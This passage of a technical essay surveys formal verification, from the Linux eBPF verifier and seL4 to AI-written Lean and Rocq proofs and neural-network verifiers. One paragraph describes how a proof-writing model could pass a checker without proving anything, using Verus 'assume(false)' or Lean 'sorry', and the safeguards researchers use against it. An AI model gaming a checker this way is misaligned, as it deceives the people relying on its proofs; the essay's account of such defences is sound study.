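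Cedar's designers kept their policy language analysable by leaving features out. Linux does something similar with eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel (the core of the operating system), for example to filter network traffic. Faulty code in the kernel can overwrite anything in memory, so Linux first checks each program with a static analyser, the eBPF verifier, and refuses to load any that doesn't pass.

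The verifier follows the paths through a program one instruction at a time. It records whether each register (a slot where the processor keeps a value) holds a number or a memory address. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values. If a program reads the first 14 bytes of a network packet, the verifier accepts the read only on paths where the program has already checked that the packet is at least 14 bytes long. Without that check, it rejects the program, even if every packet on the network is long enough.

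A program with 20 independent "if" statements can have about a million paths. To save work, the verifier skips the rest of a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier successful check already covers. It rejects the program if it hasn't finished after processing a million instructions. Until 2019 it rejected every loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but a loop that counts to ten million exceeds the limit, even though it obviously stops. Programmers therefore often have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

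The guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct, and the verifier has grown to more than 20,000 lines of C. In 2020, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own, Manfred Paul took control of a Linux computer by exploiting a mistake in how the verifier calculated ranges after 32-bit operations. Such attacks typically use a number that the verifier calculates to be 0 but that is really 1. The attacker's program multiplies this number by a large distance chosen by the attacker and adds the result to a permitted address. The verifier calculates that the address hasn't changed, but when the program runs, it reads or writes that distance away. In 2023, Google's researchers found a mistake in the verifier's rule for skipping paths, which let unsafe paths go unchecked. Most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, partly because of such bugs.

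### Covering every value, and some that never occur

The verifier's ranges are an example of abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An analyser that uses it works with descriptions of the values a variable could have, rather than running the program on particular values. The analysis is sound because each description must include every value that can occur, though it may also include values that never do.

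The following program uses a buffer with ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. The safety property is that it never writes outside the buffer.

```
i = 0
j = 10
while i < 10:
    buffer[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
    j = j - 1
buffer[j] = 1
```

Interval analysis describes each variable by a lower and an upper bound. The table gives the bounds just before the loop test "i < 10".

| Stage of the analysis | i | j |
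|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0 | 10 |
| After at most one round | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 |
| After at most two rounds | 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 |
| After widening | 0 or more | 10 or less |
| After applying the loop test | 0 to 10 | 10 or less |

Without widening, the analysis might never finish. The interval for i would settle at 0 to 10, but the one for j would keep growing downwards, because the program never compares j with anything. So after a few rounds the analyser sets every bound that is still changing to plus or minus infinity. It then makes one more pass, this time using the loop test. Inside the loop i is below 10, so it lies between 0 and 9, and adding 1 gives 1 to 10. Including the starting value 0, the interval for i is 0 to 10.

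The analyser accepts the write to buffer[i] because it happens only inside the loop, where i is between 0 and 9. It reports the write to buffer[j] as a possible violation because its range for j, "10 or less", includes 10 and all the negative numbers. This is a false alarm, because j goes down by 1 whenever i goes up by 1, so i + j is always 10. When the loop ends, i is 10 and j is 0.

Intervals can't express this, because they describe each variable separately. Octagons also record bounds on the sum and difference of any two variables, so an analyser that uses them can prove the last write safe. They are slower, because analysis time grows with the cube of the number of variables. Engineers can also tune an analyser to one family of programs. In 2003, the analyser Astrée proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight control software contain no run-time errors, such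 as division by zero, and it raised no false alarms.

Some compilers enforce a conservative rule on every program they accept. Rust's borrow checker requires that at any moment a piece of data has either any number of references that can only read it, or a single reference that can change it. This prevents one part of a program from changing or deleting data while another part is still using it. But the rule also forbids some harmless code. For example, a function can't normally hold changeable references to the first and second items of a list at the same time, because the compiler treats each one as a reference to the whole list. The programmer can avoid this with a library function that splits the list in two. That function contains code marked "unsafe", whose use of memory the compiler doesn't fully check, so somebody has to verify it another way.

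Rust's borrow checker makes later proofs easier. Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, relies on it for most questions about which parts of a program can change which data. Verus can then treat the code much like a set of mathematical functions.

### Searching to a fixed depth

Bounded model checking raises no false alarms of this kind, because it looks for actual runs that break the property, but only runs of up to k steps. A tool writes out k copies of the program's step as one logical formula:

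start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ)).

It then passes the formula to a solver. If some values of s₀ to sₖ make the formula true, they describe a run that violates the property, and the programmer can replay it. If no values do, the program is safe for its first k steps.

Suppose a programmer implements the file-and-message rule by counting reads in a single byte and allowing a send only when the count is 0. A byte holds the numbers 0 to 255, so the 256th read sets the count back to 0, and the program can then send a message. The shortest violation takes 257 actions, so a search to depth 256 does not find it.

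The search amounts to a proof if k is large enough to cover every reachable state. For the one-byte counter, 257 steps are enough. For a program with several 32-bit variables, the required depth may be too large for any solver, and finding that depth can be as hard as the original problem. Engineers therefore use bounded model checking mostly to find bugs. Some violations in real software do need long runs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mentions defects in open-source libraries that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

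### An invariant that every step preserves

To cover runs of any length, people usually look for an inductive invariant, one that a step preserves from any state where it holds, even a state the program never reaches. The buffer program has a property that is true but not inductive:

j ≥ 0 at the top of the loop.

It holds at the start, when j is 10. Now consider the state i = 3, j = 0. It satisfies j ≥ 0, and the loop continues because 3 is below 10, so the next value of j is −1. The program never reaches this state, but nothing in "j ≥ 0" excludes it, and the proof fails. The remedy is to prove a stronger statement:

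i + j = 10 and i ≤ 10.

At the start, i + j = 0 + 10 = 10. Each round adds 1 to i and subtracts 1 from j, which leaves the sum unchanged. A round begins only if i is below 10, so i is at most 10 afterwards. The statement is therefore inductive, and since j = 10 − i, it implies that j is never negative. When the loop ends, i is at least 10, so i is exactly 10, j is 0, and the last write is safe. The length of the proof does not depend on the size of the buffer, so it would be no longer for ten million cells.

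Every safe program has an inductive invariant, namely the set of states it can reach, but this helps only if somebody can describe that set. For a large program, the description may have to cover every data structure and how they fit together. In *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) recall computer scientist John Reynolds's remark that programs are either developed together with their proofs or can't be verified at all.

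They set out to refute him using a 913-line memory allocator that was already in production. The allocator is part of pKVM, the software that Android uses to keep sensitive virtual machines separate from the rest of the system. They began by turning draft specifications and invariants into run-time checks. These checks exposed many mistakes in the drafts and four bugs in the allocator, which made the proof easier. Testing can't establish that an invariant is inductive, though, because tests don't cover unreachable states like i = 3, j = 0, so an invariant that passes every test may still need strengthening once the proof begins.

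Proof tools differ in how much work people must do. In Dafny and Verus, programmers write preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code, and a solver tries to complete the proof. The Verus guide gives the example of a function that multiplies a signed 8-bit number by 8 by doubling it three times. The largest such number is 127, so doubling 100 would overflow, and Verus reports an error. If the programmer adds the precondition that the input lies between −16 and 15, the proof succeeds without further help, and Verus then checks that every call to the function meets the precondition. However, solvers usually can't carry out a proof by induction on their own.

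In Rocq (known as Coq until 2025), Lean and Isabelle, a person writes the proof as a script, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. These tools can handle much deeper arguments, but the scripts can be very long.

### What a full proof of seL4 cost

seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating-system kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe its main theorem, functional correctness, as the statement that the code does exactly what its specification says, for every input. According to Lim and colleagues, it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. About nine of those twenty went into general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. In CompCert, a verified C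 compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that theorems about seL4 often have the form {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition of an operation C and Q is its postcondition. When P and Q are the same, the theorem means that the operation preserves an invariant. Every kernel operation needs such a theorem for every invariant it might break.

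Functional correctness alone doesn't guarantee that the kernel is secure, because the specification could permit a leak. So the seL4 developers also proved security properties, which *PROMISE* (2026) lists as integrity, confinement of authority, confidentiality and noninterference. Integrity means roughly that no program can change data without permission. Noninterference is defined by comparing runs, as is the requirement that a program's messages reveal nothing about its files.

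The first version of the proof, from 2009, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Later work verified the compiled program itself for some processors, so the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct on those processors.

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on trustworthy AI, argues that proving more layers of a system together can reduce how much people have to take on trust. Suppose the proof of an application assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a default value, while the proof of the compiler allows anything to happen in that case. Each proof is valid by its own definitions, but trying to join them into one theorem exposes the mismatch. Once the joint proof succeeds, people only have to trust the top specification, which says what the application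 should do, and the bottom one, which describes the lowest layer of hardware in the proof. The essay's example is a single proof covering all the digital parts of an Internet-connected lightbulb controller.

### Sending the proof along with the program

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that the owner of a machine shouldn't have to find proofs about downloaded programs at all. In their method, proof-carrying code, the program's author does this work:

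1. The owner publishes the rule that programs must obey.
2. The author finds a proof that the program obeys it, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The owner's checker works out from the program's text exactly which statement needs a proof, and confirms that each step of the author's proof follows from earlier ones.
4. If every step is correct, the program runs without a monitor.

For the buffer program, the author has to notice that i + j is always 10. The checker only has to confirm that (i + 1) + (j − 1) = i + j, along with a few inequalities. Checking is routine even when the proof took months to find, and the owner doesn't have to trust the author. If somebody alters the program on its way to the owner, the checker derives a new statement to be proved from the altered text. The old proof fails the check unless it also proves the new statement, in which case the altered program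 is safe too.

Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on network packet filtering, the job that eBPF's predecessor did in the kernel, and checking each proof took milliseconds. The Linux kernel instead has to work out for itself that a program is safe every time it loads one. This requires a complicated analyser with a strict limit on how much work it does, whereas a proof checker can be far smaller. But proof-carrying code requires programmers to produce proofs, and for decades very few knew how.

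### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proof scripts is one of the best uses for language models. As in proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

In September 2025, off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82 percent of the Dafny tasks in Vericoding, a large benchmark, but for only 44 percent of the Verus tasks and 27 percent of the Lean tasks. Tasks vary between benchmarks. According to *VeriSoftBench* (2026), DafnyBench tests whether a model can supply missing invariants, and VERINA and CLEVER require code together with its proof. VeriSoftBench uses theorems from large Lean projects, where a proof depends on definitions scattered across the project.

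The Lean scores have since risen steeply. VERINA has 189 tasks, and in the 2025 paper that introduced it, the best model proved 4.9 percent of them at the first attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that had proved or refuted all 189 by October 2026. EasyProver uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training. One agent divides the work among others, which try different approaches or prove intermediate results and report back. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof obligations from industrial software, earlier systems had proved at most 3 percent. EasyProver proved 588 and showed that another 9 were false.

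A model that only has to satisfy a checker may find a way to pass without proving the property. Verus, for example, has an "assume" command that accepts a statement without proof, and after "assume(false)" it will verify that 2 + 2 = 5. The command is meant as a placeholder for unfinished work, and Lean has a similar one called "sorry". Ganguly and colleagues fix the theorem before the model starts, so that the model can't replace it with an easier one. They accept a proof only if it contains no "sorry" and uses no axioms beyond an approved list.

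The existing benchmarks were nearly solved, so they also built a harder one. A model writes Rust programs for competition problems, a tool translates the programs into Lean, and another agent writes statements about them. The translation keeps details that a textbook version would omit, such as fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to show that no addition overflows and no index falls outside its list. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 52.7 percent of them. It proved 84 percent of the statements about edge cases and 31 percent of the explicit contracts. Some of the remaining statements may be false, since a model wrote them, but EasyProver refuted none.

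Proofs of shorter programs have become quick and cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Isabelle has been harder for general models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) gives an example from seL4 in which two reasoning models recognised the project but couldn't correctly use one of its special proof commands. Much stronger models have come out since.

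The largest project so far works on compiled programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that developers had already written to check whether a library crashes on random data. A tool compiled each test and its library into one program and generated the statement that this program doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the repaired version. The project penalised repairs and recorded them for review, to discourage Claude from rewriting a program so drastically that it couldn't crash.

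In this way Claude proved 239 such statements and uncovered hundreds of bugs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs come to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the ratio exaggerates the achievement, because proofs about machine code are long-winded and "never crashes" is a much weaker claim than "does exactly what the specification says". OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved a statement closer to seL4's, namely that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

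### What people still had to supply

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a processor that executes instructions out of order behaves as its simpler, in-order description allows. The theorem holds for any number of cores, which no bounded search could establish. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof scripts. People sketched each intended result, refined the plan with an agent, and afterwards reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand, but they didn't have to read the proofs. The agents also found a mistake in the specification and proposed the correct repair.

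*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. x86 processors are much more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project, and harder to describe mathematically. Experts were involved here too, guiding the frontier models that worked on the proof.

Somebody also has to read the theorem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. A statement with an impossible condition is true whatever its conclusion, so Lean would accept a proof of the translation.

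Lim and colleagues argue that the fuzz tests in Anthropic's project, which people had written for a different purpose, make weak specifications. Their example is a library that reads data from a stream. A program opens the stream and can request bytes repeatedly until none are left. The library mistakenly limits each request to the stream's total length instead of the length that remains. With a stream of 64 bytes, a first request for 40 is fine, but a second request for 40 reads 16 bytes past the end. A typical fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so Claude could prove that this test never crashes even though the bug remains.

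Lim and colleagues therefore propose test programs that can make any sequence of calls the library's rules permit, and they have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs will be harder, because the sequences can be arbitrarily long and each call can depend on all the earlier ones. For the stream, the proof would need an invariant such as "the current position never exceeds the total length". The faulty library violates this invariant on the second read, but every read preserves it once the limit is corrected.

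## Verifying neural network components

A proof about an ordinary program can follow structure that a programmer put there, such as a loop and its invariant. A trained neural network is a long, fixed calculation whose thousands or millions of constants come from training, and nobody can read off what it will do. But once training stops, the network is a mathematical function f, and an engineer can state properties of it with a precondition and a postcondition:

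for every input x in region A, the output f(x) lies in region B.

If anyone retrains the network, f changes and somebody has to redo the proof.

### A rule for aircraft, and none for pedestrians

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of a prototype of this replacement. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with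 the lowest score.

One of their properties says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict":

if 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ angle ≤ 0.06, heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and other speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a heading of about 3.14 means the other aircraft is flying the opposite way. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so simulated encounters cannot cover them all. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks they checked it on.

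The property is much weaker than "the aircraft never collide", since a network that always turned towards the other aircraft would satisfy it. Another of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This was too strong. The tool found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

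For "the network recognises pedestrians", region A would have to be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that set. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest that engineers may not need to specify such a component, and could specify the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement is easy to write down, but like the delivery robot's speed rule, it depends on what the vehicle's sensors detect.

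For image networks, researchers mostly verify a substitute called local robustness:

every image within ε of the photograph x* gets the same label as x*.

"Within ε" usually means that no colour value in the image differs by more than ε. If ε is 1/255, each value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Local robustness is precisely defined, but it doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that labels a photograph of a pedestrian and every image within ε of it "lamp post" is locally robust at that photograph. The property also covers only images near the chosen photographs.

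Some useful properties compare a network's outputs on two inputs, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". Verifiers can handle these by placing two copies of the network side by side, as self-composition does for programs, which doubles the size of the problem.

### Every unit contains an "or"

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by constants, and applies a simple function to the sum z. The most common choice in this research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Written as logic, it says

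(z ≥ 0 and the output is z) or (z < 0 and the output is 0).

Everything else in an ACAS Xu network is linear. Choosing one side of each "or" leaves a set of linear inequalities, which standard algorithms solve quickly. But the network has 300 of these units, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90.

The property itself can add more alternatives, because a verifier searches for a violation and so uses the property's negation. The negation of "clear of conflict does not have the lowest score" is an "and" of four inequalities, each comparing its score with that of another piece of advice. Another property is that the network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft approaches closely from the left. Its negation is an "or", because any of the other four pieces of advice could have a score at least as low, so the verifier has to rule out four kinds of violation. For local robustness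 in a network with 200 labels, it has to rule out 199.

### A network with two units, by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two units and one output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

The equations come from an example in *Reluplex* and give the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues say that the output always equals the input, but that is true only when x isn't negative. The property to prove is that if x lies between −1 and 1, then y is at most 1.

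Interval bounds, the method used earlier for the buffer program, are too loose to prove the property. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds their sum, y, between 0 and 2. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method doesn't account for a and b depending on the same input.

Splitting each "or" into its two cases solves this.

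| First unit | Second unit | Consequence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes x | outputs 0 | x > 0 | y = x, at most 1 |
| outputs 0 | passes −x | x < 0 | y = −x, at most 1 |
| passes x | passes −x | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| outputs 0 | outputs 0 | x < 0 and x > 0 | impossible |

The property holds in every possible case, so it holds for the whole region.

A smaller region can make the split unnecessary. If x lies between 0.2 and 1, the bounds show that the first unit passes its input through and the second outputs 0, so y lies between 0.2 and 1.

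Better bounds can also avoid a split. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So a is at most (x + 1)/2, b is at most (1 − x)/2, and their sum is at most 1. The x cancels out because these bounds, unlike intervals, are written in terms of the input. This method is called linear bound propagation. In larger networks, the linear bounds are often too loose as well. The verifier then splits one unit into its two cases, recalculates the bounds for each, and repeats this where necessary, which is called branch and bound.

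One split often settles many other units. After Katz and colleagues had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the rest. Their proofs of the head-on property took 52,080 splits in total across all 42 networks, far fewer than 2^300.

### The worst case

Katz and colleagues also showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a feedforward ReLU network maps any input in one region to an output in another, when linear inequalities define both regions. So the question is decidable, unlike the questions about arbitrary programs that Rice's theorem covers, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on some networks.

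The proof uses a ReLU to compute an "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. One such unit for each clause lets a network represent any formula like "(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s)". Deciding whether such a formula can be true is a classic NP-complete problem called 3-SAT, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

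The published proof has two gaps. First, the network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the proof needs an extra test that rejects everything strictly between 0 and 1, but the test it gives accepts ½. Requiring x − 2·max(0, x − ½) to be 0 would work, since only 0 and 1 satisfy this in that range. Second, the claim that a computer can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it fails if the input has too many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing limit on the number of digits. It expands Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which shows that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

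### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' tool took about 11 minutes per network to check the head-on property and 50 hours to check another, and it timed out on a few questions.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. The table gives its results on some of the question sets.

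| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
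| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its questions only a single pixel can change. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but they contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU, and that set's organisers removed the questions that a simple method could answer.

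An entry called SuperSimple shows how much the case splits contribute. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, but never splits into cases. It answered 46 percent of the questions in the main track. On ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

One benchmark set uses the construction from the NP-hardness proof to turn random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100 instances. NP-hardness guarantees only that some networks are difficult to verify, and the ones in this set evidently were not.

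Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small colour photographs that labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labels 57 percent of the images correctly, with a proof for only 35 percent.

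These properties each concern a single output, but a controller produces thousands during one flight. A verifier can cover runs of any length by combining the controller with equations for the vehicle's motion and proving that every safe state leads to another safe state. This is an inductive invariant, like the one for the buffer program. One set in the competition contains 12 problems of this kind, on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, half of them by finding a counterexample. The proofs assume that the equations describe the real vehicle correctly.

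### When a verifier is wrong

The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The winner received one penalty, on a set of questions with hidden counterexamples that tests whether verifiers are sound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none and solved 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

However, the rules can't catch every mistake. When a tool reports a violation, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. When a tool reports that a property holds, it doesn't have to supply a proof that a small, independent checker could confirm, as Lean and Rocq do. The organisers notice a wrong "holds" answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than the winner could prove. ACT's answers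 may be correct, but the set contains hardly any false properties, so a program that always answered "holds" could have got the same score. ACT received 10 penalties on other sets.

For some tools, "verified" also has a weaker meaning. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one entrant, NNV, has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

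### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds the result of every operation. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In arithmetic that keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0, because the 1 is rounded away in the first step, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 is 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

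Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it actually runs. They built test networks whose behaviour depends on the computer's arithmetic. One classified 98 percent of handwritten digits correctly at one level of precision and 0.1 percent at another. All the verifiers they tested, including a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified some of these networks. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof wouldn't apply to the network that runs.

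This is a serious problem if the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually small and matter mainly when two scores are almost equal. Szász and colleagues didn't measure how often ordinary networks violate properties that verifiers have proved. The hardest of their test networks didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, although it could in another.

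An engineer can fix the precision, rounding and exact order of operations on the machine that will run the network, and have the verifier calculate its bounds in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then sound for the running network. Fixing these details is practical for a small controller on a dedicated chip, but much harder for a large model spread over many processors.

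The competition has the same difficulty with counterexamples. Until 2026, its organisers accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly in the permitted region, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

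### Large language models

Language models are built from transformers, whose inputs are sequences of symbols of varying length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a sequence and accept or reject it. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it accepts any sequence at all. Their proof assumes that

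- the input can have any length,
- each attention step (the operation that combines information from different positions) uses only the positions with the highest score, whereas most real models give every position some weight, and
- the numbers that mark positions can grow without limit.

The problem is still undecidable if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It becomes decidable if every number has a fixed number of bits. It is also decidable if the input has a maximum length, because an algorithm can then try every sequence. Deployed language models have both limits, so this theorem doesn't rule out verifying them, as Agarwal acknowledges in a paper on certifying alignment.

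Trying every sequence isn't feasible, though. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has about 10^470 possible inputs of 100 tokens. Sälzer and colleagues also prove that even with fixed-width numbers, the general problem is at least as hard as any in NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems no algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

Experiments on language models have covered only very narrow properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the next token from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong, and with a factor of 2, the researchers found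 no wrong ones. This is useful evidence, but it isn't a proof, because the factor was chosen for passing the tests. Changing the words of a prompt, which is how people try to make a model misbehave, also usually alters these numbers by much more than 0.002.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are closer to a practical use. One is meant to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another handles medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those. For each test, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier then checked whether the small network labels every point in the box correctly. It found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence. A successful proof doesn't cover rewordings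 outside the box, and it makes no assumptions about the language model that produced the numbers.

None of this comes close to a proof that a large language model never gives dangerous advice. The leading models are far larger than GPT-2. "Dangerous advice", like "pedestrian", also has no formal definition, so a verifier would have no property to prove even if it could handle networks of that size.

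An engineer can still prove properties of the ordinary software around such a model, like a database's check on deletions, because the proof can cover any text the model might produce.

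## Judging a claim that a system is provably safe

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its painkiller pump is provably safe. A proof about the pump's software can cover only what the software does, such as how often it turns the motor. The hospital cares about how much of the drug reaches the patient, which the software doesn't measure. To judge the claim, one has to find out how the motor's turning determines the dose the patient receives.

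### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, describe this connection in general terms. A requirement states what the customer wants to be true of the world. A specification states what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world. Facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does link the two. If R is the requirement, S the specification and E the facts about the environment, the engineer has to show that

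S and E together imply R.

Showing that the software meets S is a separate task, and program verifiers usually do only that one. For the pump, the three parts might be:

- R: the patient receives at most 10 milligrams of the drug in any hour.
- S: the software turns the motor by at most 100 steps in any hour.
- E: each step pushes out at most 0.1 millilitres, the bag contains at most 1 milligram per millilitre, and the patient gets the drug from no other source.

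A hundred steps push out at most 10 millilitres, which contain at most 10 milligrams, so R follows. If a nurse instead hangs a bag that contains 5 milligrams per millilitre, the software still turns the motor by at most 100 steps an hour, and every theorem about it is still true, but the patient can receive 50 milligrams in that hour. The error would not appear in a log of motor steps.

The manufacturer could add a scanner that reads the label on the bag, and have the software refuse any bag whose contents are too strong. The proof then assumes that the label is correct, which a hospital pharmacy can check. Engineers can rarely remove every assumption, but they can often replace one with another that is easier to check.

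Jackson and Zave's own example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The software can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and can lock and unlock it, but can't detect people entering. The derivation therefore relies on facts about the turnstile, for instance that nobody can push a locked barrier and that a hydraulic damper guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. The software has that long to lock the barrier after the last paid visitor pushes it. Jackson and Zave recommend waiting for part of this time before locking, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. But if the damper wears out and the next visitor pushes after 500 milliseconds, software that waits 700 will let that visitor in free while still meeting its specification.

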